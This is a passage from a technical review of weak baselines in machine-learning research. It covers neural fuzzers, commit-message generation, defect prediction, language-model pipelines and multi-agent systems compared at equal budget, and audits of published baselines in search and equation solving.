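A more basic problem with the neural fuzzers is that their networks predict nearly the same coverage for every input. Many edges are reached by almost all inputs or by almost none. If 3 inputs in 100 reach an edge, a predictor that always answers "not reached" is right 97 percent of the time, but its gradient is zero everywhere. The MTFuzz paper reports an average accuracy of about 95 percent, which could hide this problem. The paper did change the training to reduce the imbalance. Its F1 scores, which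 give no credit for correct "not reached" answers, were between 62 and 84 percent.

The network also can't guide the fuzzer toward unseen code, because it learns only about edges that some input has already reached. Wu and colleagues had explained this limit a year earlier. The gradient identifies which bytes control a condition on the way to a known edge, and changing those bytes may send the program down the neighboring branch. This helps only if no earlier input has taken that branch. In a small program, inputs soon reach most of the neighboring branches, which may be why Neuzz did better on large programs.

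Nicolae and colleagues also built Neuzz++, which fixes the practical problems they found. It beat Neuzz and PreFuzz on 21 of the 23 programs, and would have looked like a clear advance if compared only with other neural fuzzers. But standard fuzzers still beat it on most of the programs.

### The reply from Neuzz's inventors

In *When Revisiting is Wrong!* (She, Pei and colleagues, 2024), five of Neuzz's six inventors argue that the rerun's main conclusion is "entirely wrong". They list four errors: a bug in how the rerun started programs in persistent mode, a program crash, a mistake in collecting the network's training data, and another in collecting the results. They add that Nicolae and colleagues trained the network on noisy data without cleaning it properly, which greatly reduced Neuzz's performance.

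These complaints are serious because such errors would not affect every fuzzer equally. AFL has no neural network, so bad training data would lower Neuzz's score but not AFL's. Persistent mode is also easy to get wrong. Some code runs only when a program starts, and data left over from one input can affect the next, so a small mistake can corrupt Neuzz's training data, which records which edges each input reached.

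After correcting the errors, She and colleagues ran Neuzz against AFL on four programs, five times each, and found that Neuzz performed better. Nicolae and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

Five runs are enough to establish a large and consistent difference on one program, but four programs are too few to show that one fuzzer is better in general. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, Neuzz ranged from 31 percent below AFL to 181 percent above it, so the choice of four programs could decide the result. The rebuttal's experiment also leaves out AFL++, so it doesn't test whether a neural network adds anything to the best available fuzzer, which is the question that made the 2023 study important.

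The count of 20 programs out of 23 against Neuzz is therefore in doubt until someone independent checks the alleged bugs. Other evidence against the original claim doesn't depend on the disputed code. Wu and colleagues ran their own experiment and found that Neuzz had a 10.5 percent lead over AFL. They also described the limits of the gradients before the 2023 study. The best test would be to run the corrected Neuzz beside AFL++ on all 23 programs. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (Wienczkowski, 2026), a survey of the field, still repeats Neuzz's original gain over AFL.

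### Related questions on Stack Overflow

The missing baseline in fuzzing was a strong tool that took years to develop, while for several other code tasks it was a simple method that a student could write in an afternoon.

In an early case, Bowen Xu and colleagues (2016) trained a neural network to judge whether two questions on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask and answer questions, were duplicates, closely related, loosely related or unrelated. In *Easy over Hard* (2017), Fu and Menzies instead used a support vector machine, a standard classifier that looks for the widest gap between categories. They tuned it with differential evolution, a simple search that combines settings from a small group of candidates to make new ones and keeps whichever work better. The tuned classifier did about as well as the network, and sometimes better, in 10 minutes rather than 14 hours.

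Bowen Xu and three other researchers then repeated the comparison on a larger dataset in *Prediction of Relatedness in Stack Overflow* (2018). Both methods scored much lower than before, and the support vector machine was still slightly more accurate. But it lost the 84-fold speed advantage it had on the smaller dataset, because its running time grew so quickly with the amount of data that it was now much slower than the network. A lighter version of the support vector machine was faster than both.

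Neural methods have since done better on this task. In 2021, a network with an attention mechanism, which learns which words in the two questions to compare, outperformed the earlier methods. He and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Learning for Stack Overflow Posts*, then got good results by fine-tuning language models such as CodeBERT.

### Commit messages

A commit message is a developer's short description of a code change. In 2017, Jiang, Armaly and McMillan treated writing these messages as a translation problem. Their network took a diff, which lists the lines a change added and removed, and produced an English sentence.

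Zhongxin Liu and five colleagues examined this system in *Neural-Machine-Translation-Based Commit Message Generation* (2018) and noticed that most of the network's good messages were for diffs that closely resembled one in the training data. They therefore wrote NNGen, a program that copies a message from the training data. It finds the five training diffs whose counts of each word are most similar to the new diff's, picks the one whose text overlaps most with the new diff, and reuses its message.

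| BLEU score | Neural translation | NNGen |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 31.9 | 38.6 |
| After removing noisy messages | 14.2 | 16.4 |

NNGen scored 21 percent higher on the original data and was more than 2,600 times faster. Liu and his colleagues also found that about 16 percent of the messages were noise, either written by automatic tools or describing trivial, repetitive changes. Removing them cut both methods' scores by more than half, so much of their apparent skill came from messages that had little value.

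Etemadi and Monperrus (2020), in *On the Relevance of Cross-project Learning with Nearest Neighbours for Commit Message Generation*, found that NNGen usually copies from the same project, although it searches the changes from every project in the training data. An even simpler and faster version that searches only that project had a higher BLEU score.

Language models now clearly outperform copying on this task. Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Commit Message Generation with Large Language Models*, cleaned the most widely used dataset, reran the earlier methods on it and found that language models did better. Because BLEU measures only overlap with the developer's wording, they also had people rate the models' messages for accuracy, completeness, readability and fit with a project's conventions. GPT-3.5, now an old model, did best overall. Retrieval was still useful, as the models'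 messages improved substantially when similar past changes were retrieved and added to the prompt as examples.

### Predicting which changes contain bugs

Just-in-time defect prediction estimates whether a code change will introduce a bug, so that reviewers can look at the riskiest changes first. By 2020 the leading methods were two neural networks, DeepJIT and CC2Vec, which took the changed code and its commit message as input.

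Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Just-in-Time Defect Prediction*, retested the neural networks DeepJIT and CC2Vec on more than 310,000 code changes, about eight times as many as in the original CC2Vec evaluation. CC2Vec did not consistently beat DeepJIT, and neither consistently beat older methods based on hand-picked features, such as the number of files a change touches. The best single feature was the number of lines added. A logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) using only that feature did better than both networks and trained about 81,000 times faster.

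The result makes sense, since a larger change has more places for a mistake. It also means a network could score well by learning to recognize long changes, without learning anything about bugs. CC2Vec had another problem. Pornprasit and Tantithamthavorn (2021), in *JITLine*, found that part of the network had been trained on the test changes, without their labels. Leaving them out lowered its F1 score by 38.5 percent on one project and 45.7 percent on the other.

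Fine-tuned language models have since beaten the one-feature line-count model as well. *The Best of Both Worlds* (Ni et al., 2022) combined CodeBERT with 14 hand-picked features, including the number of lines added. The combined model ranked a random buggy change above a random clean one about 88% of the time, compared with 78% for DeepJIT and 69% for the line-count model. Guessing would score 50%.

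In the same comparison, the new method has an F1 score of 0.43 and the line-count model 0.06. The line-count model's low score is probably due more to its cut-off than to its ability to rank changes. Few changes contain bugs, so a logistic regression with the usual cut-off of 50 percent labels almost every change clean. A lower cut-off would have given a more useful baseline without adding any features.

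## Language-model pipelines at equal budget with simpler use of the same model

Many recent methods are pipelines, programs that call a language model repeatedly and combine the replies. One call may write a draft, another may criticize it, and a final one may choose between versions. Their developers usually compare them with a single call to the same model or with other pipelines. Both comparisons leave out the obvious alternative of using the same budget more simply, for example by asking the model the same question many times. Konstantinou and colleagues came close to testing this when they compared four test generators with a plain model plus a repair loop, but they didn't give each method the same number of tokens.

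### What repetition alone can do

Suppose a model solves a programming problem with probability p on each attempt, and running the problem's tests shows whether an attempt is correct. With k independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 30 percent chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, at least one of ten attempts will succeed 97 percent of the time. A pipeline that makes ten calls and solves 60 percent of such problems doubles the score of a single call, but it does much worse than ten plain attempts.

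Repetition usually helps less on a real benchmark, because some problems are harder than others. A model that solves half the problems 60 percent of the time and never solves the rest also scores 30 percent with one call, but ten attempts raise its score only to about 50 percent. Researchers therefore can't infer the strength of the equal-budget baseline from the single-call score and have to run the baseline.

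Giving a model many attempts at a problem can greatly raise its accuracy. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) cites AlphaCode, a program for coding contests, whose accuracy rose from almost zero with one attempt to more than 15 percent with 1,000 attempts and more than 30 percent with a million. A problem counted as solved if any of the program's top ten answers was correct. When no test can check the answers, the simple alternative is a majority vote, in which the model answers the same question several times and the most common answer is used.

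### Retrying and self-repair

Kapoor and colleagues reran three published coding agents, LDB, Reflexion and LATS, on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. The agents run the model's code and, if it fails the example tests, debug it, reflect on the mistake or explore alternatives. The researchers added three simple baselines. "Retry" calls the model again, up to five times, whenever the code fails the example tests. "Warming" does the same but makes the replies a little more random each time. "Escalation" starts with a cheap model and moves to more expensive ones after each failure.

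Warming was about as accurate as the best agent. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50 percent more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times more. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no paper that had compared its agent with any of these three baselines on HumanEval. They found that many published scores were higher than the best of their five reruns, while some published baseline scores were lower than the worst.

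HumanEval is an easy benchmark, and good models already scored close to the maximum, so an agent could improve on them only slightly. Kapoor and colleagues accepted that planning and reflection might help on harder tasks. Their result shows only that the published gains on HumanEval were not evidence that these techniques help.

A year earlier, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) examined one technique, self-repair, more closely in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* In self-repair, a model writes a program, runs it on the tests, explains why it failed and writes a corrected version. Olausson and colleagues compared this with having the model write the same total number of programs from scratch. If self-repair uses n initial programs and r repairs of each, the baseline gets n + nr programs.

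The result depended on the split between initial programs and repairs. On APPS, a harder set of programming problems, GPT-4 with 10 initial programs and one repair of each (20 in total) solved 1.05 times as many problems as it did with 20 fresh programs. With 2 initial programs and 10 repairs of each (22 in total), it solved 0.97 times as many as with 22 fresh programs. GPT-4's largest gain from self-repair on APPS was 8 percent. GPT-3.5 gained very little overall, but up to 34 percent on the hardest problems.

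Fresh attempts are hard to beat with self-repair because a problem the model can repair is often one it would have solved on another try. Olausson and colleagues suspected that the model's explanations of its errors were the weak step. They collected 80 explanations from programmers and 80 from GPT-4 for the same 40 failing programs. Clear mistakes appeared in 32 of GPT-4's explanations and 7 of the programmers'. GPT-4's repairs passed the tests 52.6 percent of the time when it worked from the programmers' explanations and 33.3 percent when it worked from its own.

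Counting programs slightly favors self-repair, because the count leaves out the tokens used for explanations. Olausson and colleagues repeated the analysis with a token budget and found the same overall trends. They used models from 2023, and newer ones may diagnose their own errors better.

### Code evolution and two simple baselines

Code evolution applies the same idea on a larger scale. The pipeline prompts a model to write a program, scores it, then prompts the model to improve on selected earlier programs, often for hundreds of rounds. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve used this method to improve bounds on several mathematical problems. ShinkaEvolve, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, is an open-source system of the same kind.

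Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared ShinkaEvolve with two baselines that each fit in a single file of code:

- **Independent sampling** sends the model the same prompt over and over and keeps the program with the best score.
- **Sequential sampling** asks for 20 programs, picks three at random from those that ran without an error, and shows them with their scores in the prompt for the next 20. It does this for ten generations and then starts again from scratch.

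Sequential sampling doesn't favor high-scoring programs when it picks the three examples, so it lacks the selection step that gives evolution its name.

All three methods had $20 per problem, the same short prompts and models from the Gemini 2.5 family. The nine problems came from the AlphaEvolve paper. In one, the program must fit 26 circles into a square without overlaps and make the sum of their radii as large as possible. Robert Lange, a creator of ShinkaEvolve, helped with the runs, and the researchers tuned some of its settings after finding that the defaults were not competitive, so poor setup probably doesn't explain ShinkaEvolve's results.

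| Problem | Better if | Record before AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.5098 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.8892 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3523 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap | Lower | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
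| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1447 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Ratio of largest to smallest distance | Lower | 12.890 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles | Higher | 0.036 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | Higher | 592 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Circle packing | Higher | 2.634 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two problems, tied on two and lost on five. Sequential sampling beat it on four, tied on two and lost on three. So on these problems, repeating the prompt was somewhat worse than evolution, and showing the model earlier programs was enough to close the gap.

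ShinkaEvolve and sequential sampling each beat the earlier record on four of the nine problems, and independent sampling did so on two. Three of sequential sampling's four wins over ShinkaEvolve came on problems where both fell short of the earlier record. On the kissing number, for example, sequential sampling reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve 402, but mathematicians already had 592. Of the three methods, only ShinkaEvolve beat the earlier record on the second autocorrelation inequality, although AlphaEvolve had already reached a slightly better 0.8962. ShinkaEvolve and sequential sampling seem to have done about equally well, so ShinkaEvolve's added complexity showed no clear benefit.

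Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem because each run of all three methods cost more than $70, and a second run could have changed several results. Sequential sampling also matched or beat AlphaEvolve on four problems, but that comparison is not at equal budget. AlphaEvolve's budget is unknown and probably much higher, and its prompts contained more expert knowledge.

### Prompts and problem statements

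Expert knowledge in a prompt can change a comparison even when the budgets match. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing includes the best known result and suggests which arrangements and optimization routines to try. The system reached its published result in all three runs with that prompt and in one of three with a minimal prompt. Six runs are too few to be sure that the prompt made the difference. If four of the six would have succeeded with either prompt, a split at least this favorable to the standard prompt would happen by chance one time in five.

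The expert prompt didn't help the baselines. Independent sampling scored 2.626 with it and 2.632 without it, and sequential sampling scored 2.621 with it and 2.6359 without. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that the hints were written to correct ShinkaEvolve's particular mistakes. If so, giving every method the same prompt may still favor one of them. Their main experiment used minimal prompts for all methods, which removes that advantage but also means that ShinkaEvolve ran without a prompt tuned for it.

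How a problem was set up mattered more than the search method. On the uncertainty inequality, all the methods improved the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When the researchers rewrote the problem so that the programs could search a larger class of functions, all three reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large.

### Evolved agents and a majority vote

The same researchers tested whether code evolution can design agents. Each program is a plan for using a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, up to ten times to answer a question from AIME, an American mathematics competition. They searched for the plan with the best score on the 2024 questions, then tested it on the 2025 questions. They compared ShinkaEvolve, independent sampling and ADAS, an earlier system for designing agents, with a majority vote over five or ten answers, which requires no search.

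All the automatically designed agents did worse than the majority vote on the 2025 questions. Their accuracy fell by more than 10 points between the two years, while that of the majority votes fell by only about 5. The 2025 questions were probably harder, but that doesn't explain the agents' whole drop.

Most of the rest is probably the best-of-many effect, since each design's score came from only three passes over 30 questions. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that reducing the standard deviation of a score to half a point would take about 60 passes. With three passes, the standard deviation would be about 2.2 points, so the best-scoring of 50 equally good designs would look about 5 points better than it is. When they retested the chosen designs with ten passes, those from ShinkaEvolve and independent sampling did about equally well. Independent sampling found a better design when they retested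 its most promising candidates before choosing one, and that design did about as well as a majority vote of ten.

### Where evolution keeps its lead

Sequential sampling beat AIDE on six of ten Kaggle machine-learning competitions with a 24-hour limit, but independent sampling beat it on only two. AIDE is a code-evolution system built for such competitions. Both baselines needed an extra loop that debugged each program until it ran, because first attempts almost always crashed. Each baseline beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten optimization problems from ALE-Bench, where every method could write 50 programs.

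In each area, at least one of the two baselines kept up with the more complicated system, but a user would have to know in advance which one to run. Both take little enough compute to include in any evaluation.

*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) found a clear advantage for evolution over repeating the same prompt in writing small programs that divide a mobile network's capacity among different uses. Each method could ask Claude Haiku 4.5 for 64 programs and had ten runs. Evolution started with 16 programs and used the other 48 to improve on them, in 12 rounds of four. It kept finding better programs throughout, while repeating the prompt gained little after the first few programs.

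This experiment had no equivalent of sequential sampling, which shows the model earlier programs without selecting the best ones. It therefore can't show whether evolution's advantage came from selection or just from giving the model earlier work to build on. The results on the mathematical problems suggest that much of the advantage came from the earlier work.

Differences between complicated systems may also be small. In *The Little Scientist* (2026), three open-source code-evolution systems with different designs scored between 0.852 and 0.862 on the same held-out data (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

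### One agent or several for code review

Multi-agent systems divide a task among several copies of a model, each with its own instructions. Researchers usually compare them with a single agent that makes one pass and uses far fewer tokens.

Li, Dam and Ahmed (2026), in *When Single Agent Is Enough*, compared multi-agent and single-agent systems on code review, which seems well suited to specialists. In one of their systems, Hydra-Reviewer, 18 agents each check one aspect of a code change, such as security or naming, and another model call merges their comments. Its single-agent counterpart puts all 18 sets of instructions into one prompt. They also built a pair of systems whose agents can look up information and run code-checking tools. One gives all the tools to a single agent, and the other divides the checking tools among several agents that pass the work to one another.

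All four systems used GPT-4o mini on 328 Java code changes. Other language models judged the comments, using rubrics from earlier studies:

| System | Accurate comments | Comments that ask for a change | Relevance, out of 10 | Mean tokens per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydra-Reviewer, 18 agents | 48.6% | 89.3% | 8.27 | 47,222 |
| The same instructions in one prompt | 55.8% | 94.7% | 8.72 | 1,610 |
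| Team of agents with tools | 74.9% | 79.6% | 8.23 | 35,031 |
| One agent with tools | 63.6% | 97.8% | 8.56 | 3,667 |

The single prompt beat Hydra-Reviewer on every measure with about one twenty-ninth of the tokens. In the second pair, the team's comments were fully accurate 11 percentage points more often than the single agent's, a difference unlikely to be due to chance at this sample size. But one in five of the team's comments didn't ask for any change to the code, compared with about one in 50 of the single agent's. Li and colleagues call the single agent's accuracy only slightly lower, which understates the team's advantage on what may be the most important measure for a reviewer.

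Li and colleagues then tested how well the systems could correct code themselves, following comments written by people. Judges counted the remaining problems in 18 categories. They report that the single prompt left significantly fewer problems than Hydra-Reviewer in 14 categories, but their averages show this in only 12. In the other two of the 14, syntax and project conventions, Hydra-Reviewer left significantly fewer. With tools, the single agent and the team were about equal in 16 categories, and the single agent did better in two.

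The judges are a weak point, because their problem counts agreed only moderately with those of two experienced programmers (correlations of 0.40 to 0.68). The budgets were also far from equal and favored the multi-agent systems. With an equal budget, the single agent could write many reviews and combine them, but nobody has tested whether that would close the 11-point accuracy gap.

### An argument for one agent

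In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) set the same limit for single-agent and multi-agent systems on thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. They also gave a theoretical reason to expect one agent to do better.

Call the correct answer Y, everything a single agent can see C, and the messages that several agents pass to each other M. The agents write their messages from what is in C, so M can't contain any information about the answer that C lacks. In the notation of information theory,

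I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. This is the data processing inequality. It implies that the lowest possible error rate with C is no higher than with M. The proof is short. Anyone who has C could write the same messages and then answer from them exactly as the last agent would, so having C can never be a disadvantage.

The inequality describes the best possible use of the information, and a real model may fall far short of that. In Tran and Kiela's experiment, the single agent's average accuracy rose from 29.0 to 42.1 percent when the limit went from 100 to 2,000 thinking tokens. The same reasoning would wrongly imply no gain, because the model's thoughts contain no information about the answer beyond what it already had. Thinking helps because using information takes computation, and the inequality doesn't determine whether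 one agent or several will compute better. It also doesn't cover agents that gather new information with tools.

Tran and Kiela predict that a single agent should outperform several when it uses its context well, and that several may catch up when it doesn't.

### Tests at equal thinking limits

The experiments used four models and two sets of questions that require combining several facts, FRAMES and the four-step questions in MuSiQue. The five multi-agent designs included a sequential design, in which a planner splits the question into steps and each agent passes its result to the next; a debate, in which two agents answer and criticize each other before a judge chooses; and an ensemble, in which several agents answer independently and a judge picks one. The table gives the average accuracy over all four models and both sets of questions.

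| Limit on thinking tokens | One agent | Sequential | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

A single agent had the highest average at token limits of 500 and above. It led the sequential design by about 4 points at most limits, but the debate and the ensemble nearly matched it by 5,000 tokens.

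The advantage of several agents at the 100-token limit is partly a token-accounting error. Gemini does not strictly enforce the limit, and at that setting Gemini 2.5 Pro's reported usage was 310 thinking tokens for the debate and 84 for the single agent.

With Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue, debate beat the standard single agent at all six token limits, by 3 to 10 points. Tran and Kiela also tried a single agent with a longer prompt that asked it to consider several interpretations of the question, and debate beat that one at five of the six limits. These results don't fit their general finding that one agent is as good as any team except at the lowest limit. But debate used more of its allowance, so the budgets were not equal in practice. At the 10,000-token limit, Gemini's reported count was 6,615 thinking tokens for debate and 1,522 for the standard single agent. The extra accuracy may have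 come from the extra thinking.

When a single agent matched several agents, it often used far fewer tokens. With Qwen3-30B on FRAMES at the highest limit, the single agent and the ensemble both scored 26.3 percent, but the single agent used 1,307 tokens and the ensemble 5,571. Small gaps are hard to judge because a few of the published confidence intervals don't contain their own scores.

The ensemble is also close to the majority vote that Gideoni and colleagues used as a simple baseline, although Tran and Kiela count it as a multi-agent system. A system can therefore count as multi-agent and still be simple.

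### When the single agent loses its place

Tran and Kiela tested their prediction about imperfect use of context by damaging the model's reasoning before it answered. Qwen3-30B reasoned within a 1,000-token limit, and the researchers then deleted, masked or replaced some of the words, or inserted irrelevant sentences. Without damage, the single agent scored 26.0 percent on MuSiQue and the sequential design scored 22.9 percent.

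| Damage to the reasoning | One agent | Sequential |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of tokens replaced at random | 24.3% | 21.7% |
| 50% replaced | 23.1% | 22.3% |
| 70% replaced | 20.0% | 22.5% |
| 70% of words masked | 22.0% | 23.1% |
| 70% of words deleted | 22.9% | 21.5% |
| 30 irrelevant sentences inserted | 25.6% | 23.3% |

Using several agents was clearly better only when 70 percent of the tokens were random. The sequential design's performance hardly changed, probably because the damage affected each agent's private reasoning but not the short messages between agents. The experiment supports the prediction in principle, but only extreme damage reversed the ranking. Random tokens also don't closely resemble the usual reason for worrying about context, a long or confusing set of documents.

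On 1,175 MuSiQue questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 124 correctly only as a single agent and 72 correctly only in the sequential design. The agents in the sequential design considered about twice as many people, places and things as the single agent did. This sometimes turned up an answer that the single agent had missed, but more often it led them away from the question.

With unlimited thinking, the difference between the two designs almost disappeared in the newest model tested, Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 49.1 percent as a single agent and 48.9 percent in the sequential design.

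### Which budget should be equal

The budget can be money, tokens, time or the number of candidates tested, and the choice can change which method wins.

Monetary cost matters most to someone choosing a system to use. Kapoor and colleagues recommend comparing costs for that purpose, but not for scientific comparisons of models, because prices fall over time and differ between providers. They suggest also publishing token counts so that readers can recalculate the cost at current prices. The cost must also reflect how people will use the system. On NovelQA, a benchmark of questions about whole novels, developers ask all the questions about a novel at once, and looking up relevant passages costs half as much as giving the model the entire book. If users ask one question at a time, as they normally would, looking up passages costs less than a twentieth as much as giving the model the book.

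Tokens are a good measure of budget when every method uses the same model, but the count should include the input, because a pipeline that sends a long history with every call can use many tokens without writing much. Hidden reasoning is harder to count. At the 10,000-token limit, the reported count for Gemini 2.5 Flash as a single agent was 1,687 thinking tokens per MuSiQue question, while the visible reasoning came to about 359. Tran and Kiela could control only the limit they requested, so they compared methods at equal requested limits.

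On the mathematical problems, both of Gideoni and colleagues' baselines took one to three hours per problem, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve, although all three cost $20. Independent sampling can be faster because it can send all its requests at once, while an evolutionary search has to wait for earlier results.

When testing a candidate costs more than writing it, the right limit is the number of candidates tested. Testing one agent design on the competition questions typically costs $1 to $10, far more than asking a model to write it. On the mathematical problems, counting programs instead of dollars slightly reduced the baselines' chances of matching ShinkaEvolve, because ShinkaEvolve's programs were a little cheaper to produce.

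A search can also save money if the program it finds is used often enough. In *Discovering Practical Algorithms for Least Squares using Language Models*, Pirazzini and Lange (2026) used ShinkaEvolve to write faster programs for a standard problem in statistics, at about $10 per search. They estimate that a search recovers its cost after about 500 uses on a large task when the alternative is a slow but robust program, and after about 70,000 uses on smaller tasks when the alternative is already optimized. They also describe repeated sampling as the first natural thing to try for finding such programs.

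Comparing methods at a single budget can be misleading even if the budget is equal. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three evolutionary search strategies on five tasks and varied both the number of separate runs and the number of rounds in each. On one task, the strategy that looked worst with one run was the best with 40. On another, the usual number of rounds was too high, and spending the money on more runs would have been better. They therefore recommend reporting results for many combinations of runs and rounds.

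*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) sets a maximum cost for each agent run and records what the agent spends during the run. Researchers can then calculate how many tasks the agent would have solved at any lower limit, in dollars or tokens, without running it again.

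## How common weak baselines are: audits of published papers

An audit estimates how common weak baselines are. The auditors set a rule for which papers to include, define what makes a baseline weak, and report the share of papers with weak baselines. Both the rule and the definition strongly affect that share. Reruns show what happens to a particular claim when somebody adds the missing baseline, but they give little evidence of how often baselines are weak, because researchers tend to rerun methods that they already doubt or that many people cite.

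### Search engines, 1998 to 2008

The oldest of these audits come from information retrieval, the study of search engines. The field has a yearly series of shared evaluations called TREC. Each supplies a fixed set of documents, test queries and human judgments of which documents are relevant, and the participating teams' scores stay on record. A reader can therefore check years later whether a paper's baseline was strong by comparing it with those scores.

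In *Improvements That Don't Add Up*, Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009) audited every paper from two leading conferences, SIGIR (1998 to 2008) and CIKM (2004 to 2008), that reported scores on TREC's general search tasks. Their shorter workshop paper, *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, gives the total as 108 papers, 90 of them mainly about improving search results.

Dozens of experiments reported improvements, many of them statistically significant, yet scores didn't rise over the decade. Baselines often scored below the median of the systems originally entered in TREC. Only three papers beat the best original automatic system on any of the general search collections. Terrier, a free search engine released in 2005, scored 0.248 on the 1998 collection, better than all but four of the results published after its release.

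Published scores did rise on a different task, finding the key web pages on a topic, so the method can detect progress. But the survey can't prove that weak baselines caused the stagnation, and Armstrong and colleagues accept that there are many possible explanations. It does suggest how the field failed to notice the stagnation. Each paper measured its gain against its own baseline, and the 108 papers used 83 different variants of 11 test collections, which made them hard to compare.

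### Neural rankers on one collection

In 2018 Jimmy Lin, a search researcher at the University of Waterloo, argued that neural networks had made the problem worse. His essay, *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines*, examined two recent neural papers that reported scores on Robust04, a TREC collection from 2004. He compared those scores with the scores of two older methods, BM25 and RM3. BM25 ranks documents by how often they contain the words in the query, giving more weight to rare words. RM3 takes the top results of a first search, adds their most characteristic words to the query, and searches again.

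The score was average precision, which is 1 if every relevant document ranks above every irrelevant one. The first paper's best neural method scored 0.2971, and Lin's carefully tuned BM25 with RM3 scored 0.2973. The second paper's best method scored 0.272, while the older methods scored 0.2991. The second paper reported 0.238 for plain BM25, which Lin raised to 0.2528 by tuning alone.

Lin's two chosen examples can't show how common weak baselines are, and he didn't claim they could. He and three colleagues then searched eleven conferences and journals from 2005 to 2018 for papers with results on Robust04 (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2019, *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"*). They found 130, of which 109 reported average precision in a usable form. From each of the 109, they took the best result and the strongest baseline, and compared both with the median score of the original TREC entries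 (0.258) and with RM3 at its default settings.

| | All 109 papers | 91 non-neural papers | 18 neural papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline below the TREC median | 33% | 31% | 44% |
| Best result below the TREC median | 23% | 23% | 22% |
| Best result below untuned RM3 | 60% | 58% | 67% |

With only 18 neural papers, the gap between 44 and 31 percent could easily be due to chance. The audit shows that weak baselines were common in both groups, but it does not show that neural researchers were worse than their colleagues. The highest score in the set, 0.3686, dates from 2009.

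A baseline can beat the TREC median and still score well below a tuned RM3, so 33 percent probably understates the problem. However, some of the papers were about speed or theory, and their authors had less reason to look for the strongest baseline.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether neural models improve results when added to a strong baseline. They combined the scores of five neural models with those of a tuned RM3, which by itself scored 0.3033, higher than 79 percent of the papers. Only one model, DRMM, improved on it significantly, to 0.3152. That gain of 0.012 was half the 0.024 that DRMM's inventors had reported over plain BM25. The test used one software library's versions of the models, trained on little data.

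### What changed with pretrained models

The neural rankers in that audit learned mainly from TREC's few relevance judgments. Researchers first train BERT and its successors on a very large amount of ordinary text, then adapt them to ranking. One of the first such rankers scored 0.5381 on Robust04 by nDCG@20, a measure of the quality of the top 20 results. Yang and colleagues' tuned RM3 scored 0.4514, and DRMM scored 0.4718. That ranker's lead over RM3 is more than four times DRMM's, though the experiments may have divided the queries differently.

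Lin publicly withdrew his skepticism in the December 2019 issue of the journal that had published his essay. The piece, listed online as *The neural hype, justified!* (2021), attributes his change of mind to progress in the preceding months.

His original criticism still holds for the models it addressed. According to the survey *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020), most neural rankers from before BERT failed to beat a well-tuned keyword search when training data were limited, and a second team found the same with different software and more models. An audit covers only the papers of its period, so it can't show whether the next method will beat a strong baseline.

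### Two rules for comparing equation solvers

Engineers describe moving air and water with partial differential equations, which relate a quantity's change over time to its variation in space. Most have no exact solution, so a standard solver divides space into a grid and calculates an approximate one. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. Many researchers have trained neural networks to produce the answers faster. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) checked how they measured the speedup.

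McGreivy and Hakim's first rule is to compare methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. Researchers often break it by timing a network against the very accurate solver that produced its training data. The Fourier neural operator, the most cited method in the review, took 0.005 seconds on a problem that took a standard solver 2.2 seconds, and its inventors described it as up to a thousand times faster than traditional solvers. But the network was less accurate, and a solver can also run much faster at lower accuracy. When they ran an efficient solver on a coarse grid that matched the network's accuracy, the network was only seven times faster, and it ran on a GPU while the solver ran on a laptop CPU.

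The second rule is to compare with an efficient solver for the equation. One team reported that its network was 40 to 80 times faster than a common type of solver. For that problem, a pseudo-spectral solver, which represents the flow as a sum of waves, is more than 80 times faster than the solver the team used and slightly faster than the network.

### How many papers broke the rules

McGreivy and Hakim listed 258 researchers in the area and checked the titles of everything each had published since 2016. They also checked all papers that cited either of two key works, ending their search in April 2023. They kept 82 papers that used machine learning to solve a fluid-related equation and compared its speed with a standard solver's. Of these, 76 claimed that machine learning outperformed the standard solver.

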